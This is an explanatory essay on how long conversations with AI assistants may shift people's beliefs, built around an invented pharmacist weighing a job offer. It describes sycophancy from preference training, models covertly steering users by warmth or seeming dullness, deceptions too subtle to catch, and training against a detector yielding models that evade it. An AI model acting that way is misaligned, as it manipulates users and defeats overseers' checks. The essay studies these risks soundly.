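# Noticing changes in one's own thinking when using AI

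## What it means for one's thinking to drift

Many people now talk with AI chat assistants every day about work, health, money and each other. Some writers worry that this habit causes drift, a gradual change in a person's beliefs, values, standards of evidence or manner of thinking that the person did not choose and has not noticed. One proposed safeguard is to talk with an AI that has a dramatic or unfamiliar manner, on the theory that its influence will be easier to spot than that of a smooth and polite one. Judging this proposal requires knowing what can change in a person over weeks of talking with an AI, and how anyone could tell.

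In an invented case, Ruth, a hospital pharmacist, has a job offer from a small company that sells dispensing software. She has a month to answer, and every evening she spends half an hour discussing the decision with a chat assistant. By the thirtieth evening she has decided to accept.

Her beliefs may have changed. On the first evening she would have put the company's chance of lasting three years at about even, and now she would say it will probably be fine. This kind of change is fairly easy to catch because the belief fits in a sentence. If she had written it down that evening, she could compare it with what she believes now.

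Ruth's standards of evidence may have changed too. At the start she wanted to see the company's accounts and speak to someone who had left it. Four weeks later she has done neither, and a well-ordered list of reasons feels like enough. In *Dialogue*, a written conversation between two people concerned with the risks of advanced AI, Alfour and davidad disagree about a similar question. Alfour remarks that many people sincerely tell him they would change jobs if the evidence called for it, which settles little until one knows what they count as evidence. He wants each intermediate thought tied to something one can check. davidad agrees that checking is crucial, but he also treats the coherence of an explanation as one way of tying it to reality. The difference matters for Ruth because a chat assistant can produce a coherent account of the move on any evening, and an equally coherent account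 of staying, while a former employee might tell her something that fits neither.

The third possible change is the hardest to see from the inside. When Ruth first pictured herself explaining the decision, she heard her sister's objections and her old supervisor's dry questions. Now she pictures the assistant's reply, and words her reasons to get a warm one. Alfour calls the people whose reactions one imagines while thinking one's "audience". He believes that anyone who spends long enough with another mind begins to model its reactions, even if they think little of that mind. He lists two further effects of long exposure. Associations form whatever one believes, so if a paragraph on burnout has followed every mention of the ward, the ward will bring burnout to mind. Tastes also form, so Ruth may come to find a tidy, balanced paragraph more convincing than her sister's untidy one. Alfour thinks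 all of this happens however clever or self-aware the person is. This is his own view of how minds work, and he cites no experiments for it.

davidad accepts the general picture and adds that the influence also runs the other way, since a language model adjusts to its user within a conversation faster than the user adjusts to it. Alfour doubts that the two processes are comparable, though he grants that there is some feedback between them. If he is right about the feedback, Ruth may be getting back a stronger version of leanings she brought with her.

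### Drift, learning and persuasion

Ruth may not have made a mistake, and the company may do well. Whether a person's thinking has drifted depends on how it changed, so a person can drift towards the truth.

Learning differs from drift in that the learner can usually say what she learned and why she believes it. Suppose the assistant explains how a pension transfer works, and Ruth looks up the rule and finds the explanation correct. She knows she has a new belief, and if she later learns that the rule has changed, she knows which belief to revise. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, since people also pick up true things without noticing. But if Ruth's standard of evidence has drifted lower, she cannot go back over her reasons for lowering it, because she never considered doing so.

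Open persuasion also differs from drift, because the person knows that someone is trying to change her mind. When the company's recruiter tells Ruth why she should join, she knows that he wants something and can discount what he says, though she may still give in. Hidden persuasion can cause drift, and so can influence that nobody intended. In *AI and Epistemic Agency*, Coeckelbergh (2025) distinguishes the deliberate manipulation of beliefs from unintended influences, such as an online environment in which a person meets only the views she already holds. He writes mainly about social media and search, but the distinction also applies to chat. A month of one-sided conversation can shift Ruth's view even if no one at the company that built the assistant cares where she works.

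People also change their minds deliberately. Ruth might decide that she has worried too much about salary and set out to care about it less. Her values change, but she chose the direction and can watch how it goes. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment*, an abstract from a 2023 workshop at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, argues that human values are malleable, that some ways of changing them are legitimate and others are not, and that AI systems are increasingly able to affect which changes happen. On that view, trying to prevent drift by keeping people's values fixed would be a mistake, because it would also prevent legitimate changes.

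### Would she accept the change if she knew?

A natural way to test whether a change in someone's thinking is acceptable is to tell her how it came about and see whether she endorses the change.

Suppose a friend reads all thirty conversations and shows Ruth a pattern. In the first week she let slip several times that she was tired of the hospital, and from then on the replies gave more space to the reasons for leaving. Ruth might shrug, say she had good reasons anyway, and name them, or she might be appalled. The advantage of the test is that it needs only Ruth's own judgment of the process, so nobody has to settle whether pharmacists should join software companies.

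A person whose thinking has changed deeply enough will approve of the change. Ruth gives her verdict on the thirtieth evening, using the standards she has by then. If the month has lowered her standard of evidence, she will judge the month by that lower standard and find nothing wrong. Her imagined audience poses the same problem, because when she is asked whether the process was sound, she may consult the very voice whose influence is in question.

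davidad supplies a real case of the difficulty, and he is candid about it. He believes that there is a discoverable concept of what it is to be good and that recent language models have largely grasped it. He had lost some confidence that such a concept exists, and he reports that it returned over the past year "as a result of talking to LLMs about it". He adds that this ought to make certain people very suspicious, his own self of 2024 among them. Since he has noticed the change and can say where it came from, it is not drift. But the endorsement test gives one answer if the present davidad applies it and perhaps another if the earlier one does, and nothing in the test says which of them to ask.

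Ruth's earlier self came before the influence, but she also knew less. If Ruth had spent the month learning how small companies fail, the Ruth of the first evening would be the worse judge. Her earlier view can still serve as a baseline, meaning a record or memory against which to measure a change. Ruth can use it to see that her view has moved and how far, but not whether she was right to change it.

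The test also needs information that people seldom have. The transcripts record what the assistant wrote, but not how it affected her. She also had two bad weeks on the ward and a quarrel with her sister that month, and no one can say with confidence how much each contributed.

### How an assistant gets its manner

So far the assistant could have been a talkative friend. What sets it apart is how developers make it.

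A large language model (LLM) starts out as a base model, which developers train on an enormous amount of writing only to predict what text comes next. *LLMs roleplay characters*, an introductory essay, gives the example of a product review that breaks off as the writer begins to describe how her skin feels after six weeks with a new moisturiser. Finishing the review plausibly requires some idea of who is writing, so a good predictor has to capture patterns in how different people think and write. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) compares a base model to an author who must understand the psychology of the characters in a story. If Ruth typed "Should I take the job?" into a base model, she might get an answer, three more questions like it, or the next paragraph of a novel about a woman with a job offer.

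Developers can turn a language model into an assistant by laying out the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant" and letting the model write the Assistant's lines. Even a base model will do this passably if the input begins with enough examples of a helpful assistant at work; an early version used fourteen sample conversations. Developers then train the model further on such dialogues so that its replies match what they want. Marks and Lindsey's team at the AI company Anthropic think this further training mostly refines one of the many characters the model can already portray, though they are unsure how complete that account is.

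Much of the second stage relies on human approval. In a common version, people read two replies to the same message and pick the better one. Developers train a second model to predict those picks, then adjust the language model so that its replies get high scores from the second model. Over many rounds, this produces the assistant style, the polite, fluent and agreeable manner that chat products have by default.

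Training on human ratings can also produce sycophancy, a tendency to agree with or flatter the user beyond what the facts support. A rater might compare two replies to a message like Ruth's, one calling the move brave and well considered and the other pointing out that Ruth has not yet seen the company's accounts. The rater may prefer the first because it is kinder or because she would make the same move herself, and she may not have time to work out which reply would serve Ruth better. Whatever her reason, her choice goes into the training data. The training procedure uses people's approval without direct access to their reasons, so it reinforces any agreeableness that earned the approval along with any accuracy that did. This can happen without anyone intending flattery, but it is not inevitable, since developers can tell raters to reward corrections and can train against empty praise.

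Commercial pressure may push the same way. *An uncanny moat*, an essay from November 2024, predicts "junk personalities", by analogy with food optimised for taste at the expense of healthiness. It argues that people do not tolerate character flaws in a tool, so companies competing for users will remove disagreement and independence of thought. This forecast is based on incentives and may prove wrong for particular products. The risk for Ruth is that a sycophantic assistant would favour whatever she already favours, in prose so smooth that nothing in it prompts her to stop and check.

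### Autonomy and dependence

Epistemic autonomy means forming and revising one's beliefs by one's own judgment, which includes judging well whom to trust. Ruth can take a pension adviser's word and keep her epistemic autonomy if she has a good reason to think the adviser is competent and honest. Coeckelbergh uses a related term, epistemic agency, for the control people have over their beliefs. He stresses that a person's surroundings can make it harder for her to revise a belief even when she remains free in principle to do so.

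Epistemic dependence means relying on another person or system for one's beliefs or for the ability to work out what to believe. Ruth depends on the assistant for a belief if she takes a salary figure from it, and for an ability if she can no longer set out the arguments for and against a job without opening the app. Everyone is epistemically dependent to a large extent, and philosophers disagree about how dependent a person can be and still be autonomous.

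Dependence also differs from deferral, which is accepting an AI's answer or judgment without assessing it oneself. Ruth might defer once on a tax question without harm. She might also assess every reply carefully and still drift, because the standards she uses to assess them have changed.

### The central idea

Suppose Ruth had instead spent her thirty evenings with a stranger kind of model, such as one that speaks like a stage oracle or a base model that continues her diary in raw text. According to the central idea, she would more easily notice any influence on her. The reasoning is partly that a strange manner keeps reminding her what she is dealing with, and partly that it leaves recognizable traces in her thinking. If she caught herself thinking in an oracle's cadences, she would know at once where they came from, whereas a thought such as "both options have real merit" could have come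 from anyone, including her.

In *How it feels to have your mind hacked by an AI*, a man who grew attached to a chatbot character writes that the brain can hardly tell it from a person, because the chat window looks exactly like the ones people use to talk to each other. A commenter replied that tools that let the user write into the model's text and see many alternative continuations destroy this illusion, but granted that users could still become attached. The man answered that he had seen such alternatives himself, but had explained them away and ended up embracing the weirdness.

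*An uncanny moat* recommends that chatbots speak in a plainly stylised way, like the butlerish robot C-3PO, so that no one mistakes them for people and subtle changes in society become visible as they happen. The essay also observes that ChatGPT's hedging corporate tone already marks it as a machine. This complicates the central idea, because people can easily recognise a manner and still be so used to it that it no longer puts them on guard.

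Designers have reached a similar conclusion through literary theory. Zhang and Long (2025), in *Reflecting Through Strange AI*, observe that users stop noticing a tool when it works smoothly and notice it again when it breaks down. They borrow the critic Viktor Shklovsky's term defamiliarisation, the artistic practice of making a familiar thing strange so that people perceive it afresh, and argue that strange AI could prompt reflection on how AI works. Sheta (2025), in *8bit-GPT*, built a chatbot on this principle. It runs slowly, in black and white, on a simulated Macintosh system from decades ago, and speaks in a silly manner, so that users will keep seeing it as a tool and think about how they relate to it.

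These proposals are meant to make people notice the machine, but Ruth needs to notice a change in herself. She could be aware every evening that she is talking to a computer program while her standards of evidence slip. For the proposals to help her, awareness of the machine has to maintain her epistemic vigilance, the mental checks people use to judge whether a source and its claims deserve belief. She then has to apply that vigilance to her own habits of thought as well as to the machine's claims. No published experiment appears to have tested this whole sequence directly.

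People disagree about each part of it, and about whether it addresses the right problem:

- Do people notice when their opinions change? If they mostly do, drift is rare and Ruth needs no special safeguard. If they mostly do not, a safeguard that relies on noticing starts from a weak position.
- Does an unusual style make influence easier to notice, and does the effect survive thirty evenings, by which time the oracle is an old acquaintance? A dramatic manner might also be more absorbing than a bland one, and so lower the guard it was supposed to raise.
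- Does dependence on AI weaken a person's own judgment? If it does, Ruth could lose the means of assessing a change along with the habit of looking for one.
- Can a person rely heavily on AI and still think for herself? Those who say yes see the task as learning to trust well, and for them the manner of the AI matters less than whether it deserves the trust.
- Which checks work? A written baseline, a week without the assistant or a conversation with the sister might each show Ruth more than a change of style would.

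## The view that a strange AI is easier to guard against than a smooth one

This view seems to have begun as something people felt while using different models, and nobody appears to have published a full argument for it. The closest early statement is in *GPT-3 Semantic Derealization*, a short 2024 piece by Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist who was already experimenting with language models when OpenAI released the base model GPT-3 in 2020. He finds models with assistant training more unpleasant to talk to than base models because he can feel the trained ones steering him. For example, in 2023 and 2024 ChatGPT kept pulling poems towards rhyme, even poems that had started without it. It bothers him that so many people don't notice the steering and seem to enjoy the conversation.

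Gwern could compare ChatGPT with base models, which he had watched continue text in whatever direction it was already going, so he knew roughly how a poem develops when nothing pulls it towards rhyme. Someone who has only used an assistant may assume that poems naturally move towards rhyme. On this reading, Ruth could spend a few evenings with a base model and return to her assistant with a better idea of what to look for. But rhyme is visible on the page, and a change in what Ruth counts as evidence would be much harder to see. Gwern does not report any change in his opinions.

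He does report that after a week with GPT-3 in 2020, he saw other people's tweets as prompts (text given to a model to continue) rather than as descriptions of anything. He noticed this change within days, as the central idea would predict, but a strange model had caused it. His piece is also limited as evidence because he could only write about the changes he had noticed.

### Steering, incentives and style

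*Cyborgism* (2023), an earlier essay by Nicholas Kees and the pseudonymous researcher janus, suggests why base models might feel different. Kees and janus compare a base model's text to a ball rolling over uneven ground. The ball's path follows the shape of the ground, and the model has no preferred destination. They think assistant training gradually gives a model something more like goals. When a person thinks with such a model, its preferences can end up "quietly steering the process in the background". They propose that AI safety researchers work with base models instead and supply all the direction themselves. They admit that much of their evidence is anecdotal.

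Kees and janus never claim that a person working this way would more easily notice a change in herself. The nearest remark is in an appendix, where janus says that long, open-ended work with models reveals odd phenomena that people would otherwise miss. The examples all concern the models. One is mode collapse, a trained model's tendency to give nearly the same answer repeatedly.

If Kees and janus are right, Ruth might drift less with a base model, but she could be just as unlikely to notice when she did. A base model also continues the text she gives it, so if her diary entry already leans towards leaving the hospital, the next paragraph will probably lean the same way.

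The forum user trevor worries about companies more than about training. In *All of janus's Comments + Replies*, janus answered a warning against thinking with GPT-4 with "challenge accepted", and trevor advised janus not to try. He had come to accept that independent systems run by people one knows were "weird but safe". But a large company's model might be trained in a way that rewarded keeping customers hooked, and it could learn to ration its good answers to that end. He was speculating about GPT-4, but if the danger comes from the company's incentives, a model that spoke like an oracle would be no safer than a polite one from the same company.

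Other early writing comes closer to discussing style. *Janus Simulators*, in the newsletter *Astral Codex Ten*, describes ChatGPT as no more advanced than its predecessors but better at covering up the alien nature they all share, which is an early form of the claim that smoothness hides something. Anthropic's Claude 3 models, released in 2024, could be openly theatrical. In a sample from *Claude 3 claims it's conscious*, the model whispers, in stage directions, about an AI trapped within its own programming. But *what makes Claude 3 Opus misaligned*, from the circle most attached to that model, discusses how good its character is, not whether users notice what it does to them. *An uncanny moat* comes closest to the view that a strange AI is easier to guard against. It calls for plainly stylised chatbots, though mainly to make changes in society visible.

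The strongest case for this view has to come from remarks that people made for other reasons. These remarks suggest three ways that strangeness could help people guard against an AI: by providing contrast, by breaking the illusion that the AI is a person, and by leaving traceable marks.

### Contrast

Suppose that on the first evening the model greets Ruth in the voice of a stage oracle and tells her that the hospital has had its seven years of her. People seldom notice a familiar way of speaking, but this one surprises her and makes her think about who is talking. That makes it easier for her to ask how the voice is affecting her. She feels a rush of excitement about the job, but she has learned nothing new about the company, so she may suspect that the excitement comes from the performance.

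It is doubtful that watching the AI would lead Ruth to watch her own thinking. She might just find the AI entertaining. Still, some people expect a jarring manner to put them on guard. One forum user, discussing how chatbots draw people into grand theories, predicted feeling suspicious and repelled if a model suddenly became more sycophantic. But this user had custom instructions telling the model to push back, so flattery would have stood out more than usual. The user was also predicting a reaction rather than reporting one, and only to a sudden change.

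In *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* (2026), an account of her experiments with language models, Anna Salamon recalls that ChatGPT used to write in the cadence of a "corporate customer service representative", which would stick in her head and make her hate everything. Her experience supports part of the contrast mechanism, because it shows that a model's manner can stick in someone's mind and that the person can notice when it does. But she was noticing the assistant style, which stood out because it grated on her, even though it was the most common manner an AI could have had.

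Salamon adds that models have since come to sound less stereotyped, and that she has become better at getting them out of the old cadence. The blogger nostalgebraist reports a similar impression in *llm assistant personas seem increasingly incoherent (some subjective observations)* (2026), finding the older chat models strikingly "mode-collapsed" compared with recent ones. If both are right, the assistant style itself used to put users on guard and is becoming less likely to. That would make a deliberately strange voice more useful now than in 2023, though the evidence is two people's impressions.

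### The broken illusion

The comment about non-chat tools under the 2023 "mind hacked" confession came from janus, who had built one called Loom. It uses a base model to generate several continuations of a text at once. The user keeps one, edits it or writes into it, and branches again, so the text grows into a tree. In the appendix to *Cyborgism*, janus describes generating from a handful to more than a hundred continuations, choosing one, and usually branching again within a paragraph.

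Loom weakens the impression of a person in two ways. Ruth can interrupt the model's sentence and finish it herself, instead of taking turns as she would in a chat window, so she no longer seems to be talking to someone else. The branches also contradict each other. In the same thread, janus gives the example of a character whose gender the text has not yet settled. One branch may make the character a man and another a woman. Similarly, a character may have lied in one branch and told the truth in the next. These facts would already be settled for a real person, but the model makes them up as it generates each branch.

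This could help Ruth with more than the question of personhood. If she asks whether her company will survive and gets eight continuations, the company might go bankrupt in three and double in size in two. In a chat window she would have seen only one, and perhaps taken it for a considered opinion.

A person who wants the character to be real can still treat its contradictions as forgetfulness, as the man who wrote the confession did.

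Loom itself creates another problem. janus found that choosing among branches was enough to take a text anywhere, without writing a word. If Ruth keeps the continuation she likes best every evening, by the end of the month her account of the job will fit her wishes very closely, even without any flattery from a model. She may also find the account harder to disown, since she picked every line. In another exchange, janus said that a good interface should be invisible, and reported no longer sensing a barrier between thoughts and generated text. A tool like this might stop Ruth from believing that someone else is talking, but leave her believing that she thought of everything herself.

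In *Let LLMs be LLMs*, Dahlgren imagines a much blunter way to break the illusion. A chatbot writes the essay a user asks for but surrounds it with repetitive, matter-of-fact notices about its training. It is so unlikeable that no one would try to have a conversation with it. It would probably protect Ruth from a month of drift, because she would not come back for a second evening, but it would not help anyone who needs or wants to keep talking.

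### Traceable marks

People pick up phrases from long conversations. If an AI that talks like an oracle has told Ruth several times that a closed door is also a kind of map, she may notice herself repeating it to a colleague.

A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the rarity of such a phrase helps Ruth trace it. Suppose she thinks there is a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, that any given thought about the job began with the AI. If the AI is a hundred times likelier than her other sources to produce the closed-door phrase, hearing herself use it raises the odds to 100 to 4, or about 96%. If the AI is only twice as likely as those sources to say that both options have merit, hearing herself say so raises the odds to 2 to 4, or about 33%.

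janus's own account contains a good example of a traceable idea. In 2020 janus was using GPT-3 to write branching fiction when a character interrupted a fight scene to explain that a "Loom of Time" was weaving reality. janus pressed for more, and one branch produced an operating manual for this device, complete with its interface. The real Loom followed. Few people can point to the paragraph that gave them an idea, but janus can. Even so, janus felt that the manual had put into words something already half-formed in the mind, so the paragraph was not the whole origin.

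It also helped the trace that janus had saved the trees, one of which came to about 10,000 pages. It became a running joke that whenever a collaborator proposed an idea, GPT had already suggested it days or months before. Ruth could search her assistant's transcripts in the same way, but only if she knew what to search for, such as an odd phrase. A general warmth towards small companies would not give her a search term.

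In *God is a Parasite*, Yuan describes an AI user who said, "I can't tell which ideas are mine anymore." Yuan has had the same feeling, and now asks friends whether his drafts sound like him. These are anecdotes, but they describe the failure that a strange AI voice is supposed to prevent. They also show that people can sense that something has blended into their thinking without being able to say what.

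This mechanism is limited because the mark is in the AI's wording, and a person can express the same attitude in different words. Ruth may pick up the oracle's contempt for cautious people but express it in her own flat, sensible way, without the cadence that would have revealed its source. Someone watching only for borrowed phrases would find none and might even feel reassured.

### How smoothness might lower the guard

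A defender of the central idea can also explain why people fail to guard against an ordinary assistant. Maynard (2026), in *The AI Cognitive Trojan Horse*, gives the most developed theory of how this could happen. He starts from the account of epistemic vigilance that Dan Sperber and colleagues published in 2010. In their account, people look for reasons to doubt what they hear while they are working out what it means, and provisionally accept it if they find none. This usually serves them well, because examining everything thoroughly would take far too much effort. But it also means that people can come to accept what a source says because it gives them no cause for suspicion.

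Maynard then considers the cues people use. Someone who talks fluently about pensions has usually thought about them, because it is hard to speak fluently on a difficult subject without knowledge. Taking trouble over another person's problem requires effort, which suggests goodwill. A language model writes fluently whether it is right or wrong, and its patience takes no effort. Maynard calls such features "honest non-signals". They are real features of the system, so nobody is lying, but they are not the evidence of knowledge or goodwill that they would be in a person.

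People have learned to ignore some kinds of claims that take little effort to make. Ruth discounts an advertisement that calls a product the best because she knows anyone can print those words, and she discounts the company's recruiter because he wants her to sign. The assistant's paragraph about her pension answers her exact question and looks as if it took someone half an hour to write. The assistant also doesn't appear to gain anything from her decision. On Maynard's account, Ruth can't see how little effort the paragraph took, and the self-interest that would normally warn her is missing.

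He adds two ways the guard could weaken further. Ruth may ask the assistant whether an argument is any good, letting it do the evaluation too. And because the assistant's sycophancy comes from training, it may lack the signs of calculation by which people recognise a flatterer.

This theory supports the view better for some strange AIs than for others. Maynard suggests testing whether deliberate disfluency, such as hedges and hesitation, reduces the extra credibility that fluent AI text may have. A base model that contradicts itself halfway down the page is disfluent in that sense, but an oracle is not. The whispering in Claude 3's sample is as fluent as a customer-service reply and much warmer, so by Maynard's reasoning it should lower a user's guard about as well, unless its oddness gives the user a reason for doubt. Adding hesitation is not a simple remedy, because if a designer spreads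 it evenly over right and wrong answers, Ruth can't use it to tell which answers are wrong. Maynard makes a similar point about voice assistants whose pauses and filler words do not reflect real uncertainty.

He also says vigilance should be stronger when the user has been warned, knows the decision is important, gets clear feedback about errors, knows the field, or is comparing several sources. Ruth knows her decision is important, which should help. But she is a pharmacist judging a software company's finances, the assistant is her main source, and she will not learn for years whether its advice was good. Maynard does not list a strange manner among the protections, though it might work as a kind of warning.

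Maynard speculates that sophisticated users may be more vulnerable in some respects, because they trust themselves to notice problems and so look less hard. An expert programmer may catch every invented function name but miss how the AI has framed the task. Maynard also worries about people who weave AI into their thinking so closely that its output no longer feels like something to assess. Kees and janus, who favour strange models, recommend something close to this, since they want the user to steer the model as if it were part of her own mind. They would reply that their user knows the model well enough to catch it going wrong. Maynard accepts that experience may improve judgment in this way, and he does not claim to know which effect is larger.

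Maynard acknowledges that nobody has directly tested the theory. He cites experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues with nearly 77,000 participants, in which AI-written messages shifted attitudes more than human-written ones, but notes that they measured short-term changes on particular topics. A message can also persuade because it contains more or better arguments, so the result does not show that smoothness was the cause. He also thinks people may learn to distrust fluent AI, as they learned to distrust advertising. If that happens, the smooth style could lose its advantage even if nobody makes AI strange.

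### A baseline that moves

None of the mechanisms shows how quickly a change has to happen for Ruth to notice it. The toy model below illustrates the role of speed, using invented numbers rather than measurements of real people.

On a scale from 1 to 7, Ruth rates how good an idea it would be to leave the hospital. Each session with an AI raises her rating by 0.05. To tell whether her view has changed, she compares it with a baseline, her memory of what she used to think. But after each session that memory moves 20% of the way toward her present view, so she gradually comes to remember thinking roughly what she thinks now. She notices a change only when her present view and her memory differ by more than 0.5.

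After the first session the gap is 0.05, which falls to 0.04 once her memory adjusts. The second session raises it to 0.09, and the adjustment reduces that to 0.072. The gap keeps growing until each session adds as much as the adjustment removes. If g is the gap after her memory adjusts, it settles where g = 0.8 × (g + 0.05), which gives g = 0.8 × 0.05 / 0.2 = 0.20.

For comparison, suppose one dramatic conversation moves her view by a full point and nothing moves it afterwards. The table shows the gap in each case after her memory has adjusted.

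| Session | Slow change: total movement | Slow change: gap | Single jump: total movement | Single jump: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.64 |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.51 |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.50 | 0.18 | 1.00 | 0.11 |
| 40 | 2.00 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

After forty sessions of slow change, Ruth's view has moved 2 points, say from 3 to 5, but she remembers starting at 4.8. The gap between her current view and the starting view she remembers never comes near the threshold. The jump is half the size, but the gap it creates stays above the threshold for three sessions and falls below it at the fourth. If she does not notice the change by then, she probably will not notice it later.

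The result depends on the speed of change, and the calculation doesn't include the AI's style. A strange voice would help only if it changed one of the numbers. It could make Ruth more alert, but she would have to notice gaps smaller than 0.20 to catch the slow change. It could make the early evenings so memorable that her baseline moved less. If her memory closed only 5% of the gap each time, she would notice at the fifteenth session, after moving 0.75 points. Or it could change her mind in larger steps. With the original memory and threshold, she would eventually notice any steady change faster than 0.125 points a session.

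Each of these is possible. Contrast is a reason to expect people to be more alert, and janus's story of the Loom manual suggests that strange models can influence people in large, noticeable steps. But nobody has measured these quantities for an oracle and an assistant, and strangeness may wear off. Ruth's sense of how an AI normally talks is also a baseline. If it adapts at the same rate, a voice that begins one point away from what she expects will stop seeming odd by the fourth of the forty evenings.

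In the model, Ruth can also drift less without being any better at noticing it. If a base model has no direction of its own and each session moves her 0.05 points up or down at random, most of the steps cancel. After forty sessions she will typically be about 0.3 points from where she began (0.05 times the square root of 40), which is much less drift than a steady push would cause.

An AI with a theatrical voice can push a person's thinking as steadily as a polite one can. An oracle that calls the ward a cage every evening might move Ruth by 0.05 a session, and the ward could come to feel a little smaller to her even if she laughed at the phrase each time. A commenter on *Takes from two months as an aspiring LLM naturalist* similarly suspects that people who study AIs by spending a lot of time with them end up with subtly warped judgment about how interesting and meaningful the output is.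 The commenter puts the evidence for this at one and a half cases.

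## The view that people cannot rely on noticing

A strange style can help only if people can notice an influence once something draws their attention to it. Gabriel Alfour thinks they usually can't. He argued this in a written dialogue with davidad in early 2026, and more bluntly in the comments below it. The dialogue was about whether language models have learned what it is to be good. Noticing came up because davidad said that talking to models had restored his belief in such a concept, and Alfour answered that he and others had expected this. Alfour was reluctant to analyse davidad in public, but davidad thought it was probably worth doing because many readers would use the analysis to decide whether to pay attention to him at all. They settled on discussing how anyone should weigh many hours of conversation with an AI.

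### Capture without a mistake

Developers fine-tune a language model by training it further on selected text. Alfour thinks people fine-tune themselves in much the same way on whatever they spend time with, which changes their associations, their tastes and the audience they imagine, as it did for Ruth. In the comments, a reader suggested holding one's views lightly and checking regularly whether one was becoming the person one had set out to be. Alfour replied that someone who watches a human-like entity react badly to a subject a thousand times will come to feel differently about that subject, however detached they are. If the assistant's replies went slightly flat whenever Ruth mentioned staying at the hospital, she might mention it less, even though she had told herself on the first evening that a program's moods mean nothing.

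Alfour next argues that the world seldom corrects such changes, because people rarely get sharp evidence that they are wrong. Ruth might hear that the software company has lost a customer. The company may be in trouble, or it may have dropped an unprofitable contract, or one customer may not matter much. She can keep her view by adding a small exception to it, which Alfour calls an epicycle, after the extra circles that astronomers once added to save their model of the heavens. To compare her view fairly with its rivals, she would have to track each rival and its possible exceptions, which soon become too many for anyone to manage. She would also have to think of the right rival, which he considers the hard part. The explanations that occur to her and the weight she gives to evidence both depend on what she has been exposed to.

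davidad is less pessimistic about evidence. He thinks most people set the bar too high, since any observation that fits one explanation noticeably better than another should count. He also expects people who are committed to exploring to end up in the same place, whatever route they take. Alfour objected that this doesn't happen within a human lifetime, because many great thinkers explored all their lives and still disagreed. davidad then agreed that he had not meant the human scale. That leaves little comfort for Ruth, who has a month.

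Alfour concludes from these two steps that people who take no precautions are captured by default, even if they make no mistake. He calls this being "pwnd", gaming slang for being badly beaten. He thinks it has been common since long before chatbots, for instance among public intellectuals who come to believe what their audiences want to hear and academics who spend years on whatever is fashionable.

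Alfour also argues that if Ruth's sister knows how Ruth has spent her evenings, she should learn very little from Ruth's view of what the software trade will be like in ten years, because that view mostly reflects those evenings. Treating it as a second opinion would count the assistant's influence twice. He would still listen to Ruth about situations that differ in only one or two respects from ones she has seen, such as how her ward would cope with one fewer pharmacist.

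The weakest part of the argument is the step from associations to beliefs. Ruth may think of burnout every time she thinks of the ward and still judge correctly that her own ward is a decent place to work. Alfour doesn't show how often a changed association leads to a changed conclusion. Some of his examples also suggest that people eventually notice, such as people who lose a faith they had converted to, and adults who realise much later that they have given thousands of hours to some pursuit. This is different from never noticing, though noticing late is still bad for someone who has to answer a job offer by the end of the month.

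His argument also applies to his own habit of distrusting abstract talk. That habit came from somewhere too, and he cannot confirm by introspection that it has served him well. He could easily accept this, since he relies on tying each thought to something checkable and not on knowing his own mind.

The reader who had recommended holding views lightly later came to agree in part. This reader admitted thinking, more or less, "I would know if I were impaired", and then realising that a captured person would think the same.

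### davidad's bargain

davidad says he amplified his own fine-tuning on purpose, because it let him get more information out of his conversations. He also thinks users should take advantage of how readily a model adjusts to them.

In the comments, davidad says he thinks models shape their users by responding warmly to some of their beliefs and values. He thinks models can also discourage others, much less visibly, by suddenly seeming less clever or less present. Ruth would experience that as a dull evening with the assistant and probably wouldn't think of it as pressure. Davidad thinks models could do this by 2024, when he took a week away from them to reconsider. He says that once a model has shaped someone, it is probably too late to act as if it hadn't. A person who treats her own feelings as suspect creates an inner conflict that she may not be able to sustain.

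He therefore wants users to work on the conversation as it happens, by insisting on uncompromising honesty, learning to detect increasingly subtle deceptions, and pushing back on each one they find. The aim is to make the model's overall effect on the user a deal that the user endorses. Ruth would still change over the month, but in a direction she had negotiated. The problem with endorsement remains, because the deal will have shaped Ruth by the time she approves it on the thirtieth evening.

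davidad also warns against refusing on principle to credit a model with any beliefs or preferences. He thinks this is a poor explanation of what models do, and that clinging to it strains a person's thinking and can itself lead to psychosis. If he is right, chatbots that work hard to remind users that they are tools could do some harm along with the good.

davidad admits that he would have stayed away from language models if he had cared most about his own epistemic integrity. He works with them anyway because he thinks it matters more that humanity gets through the arrival of superintelligent AI without a catastrophe, and because he believes he is unusually well suited to understanding what goes on inside models. Alfour agrees that he is well suited to the work but thinks he badly underrates how much his integrity matters. They are closer on what other people should do. In late 2024 davidad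 told people not to investigate models this way at all, and he still wants some people, especially moral and mentally healthy ones, to remain uninfluenced by models.

### The deceptions one does not find

Alfour called the advice about detecting subtler deceptions harmful and a stereotypical way for people to get captured. A user who follows it will eventually stop finding deceptions. Alfour thinks this is much better evidence that the user has reached the limit of what they can notice than that the deceptions have ended. He compares this to dealing with a person, a company or an ideological group. If someone keeps catching a company in lies, complains each time, and then stops catching any, the company has not necessarily stopped lying.

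Ruth starts with three possibilities about the assistant's replies, then reads a week of them carefully and finds no deception. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, shows how much she can learn from this. The numbers are invented, and to keep the example simple, Ruth never mistakes an honest reply for a deceptive one.

| What is true of the replies | Probability before | Chance that she finds nothing | Probability after |
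|---|---|---|---|
| No deceptions remain | 20% | 100% | 36% |
| Some remain, all too subtle for her | 30% | 100% | 55% |
| Some remain that she could catch | 50% | 10% | 9% |

Each probability in the last column is the starting probability times the chance of finding nothing, divided by 0.55, the sum of those products. The week feels like good news to Ruth because her confidence that no deceptions remain has nearly doubled. That increase comes only from evidence against deceptions of the kind she can catch. Her careful reading cannot help her tell an honest assistant from one that is too subtle for her, because she would find nothing in either case. The odds between those two are still 2 to 3, as they were before she started.

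Alfour goes slightly further, saying that the silence favours undetectable deception, whereas the table shows only that it doesn't count against it. To support this, he needs a reason to think undetectable deception likely from the start, and he finds one in how the silence came about. When Ruth objects to the lies she catches, she discourages only the kind she can catch. AI safety researchers warn against doing the same thing in training, because penalising a model whenever a detector catches it misbehaving may produce a model that evades the detector. Alfour uses the nickname for this practice, "The Most Forbidden Technique".

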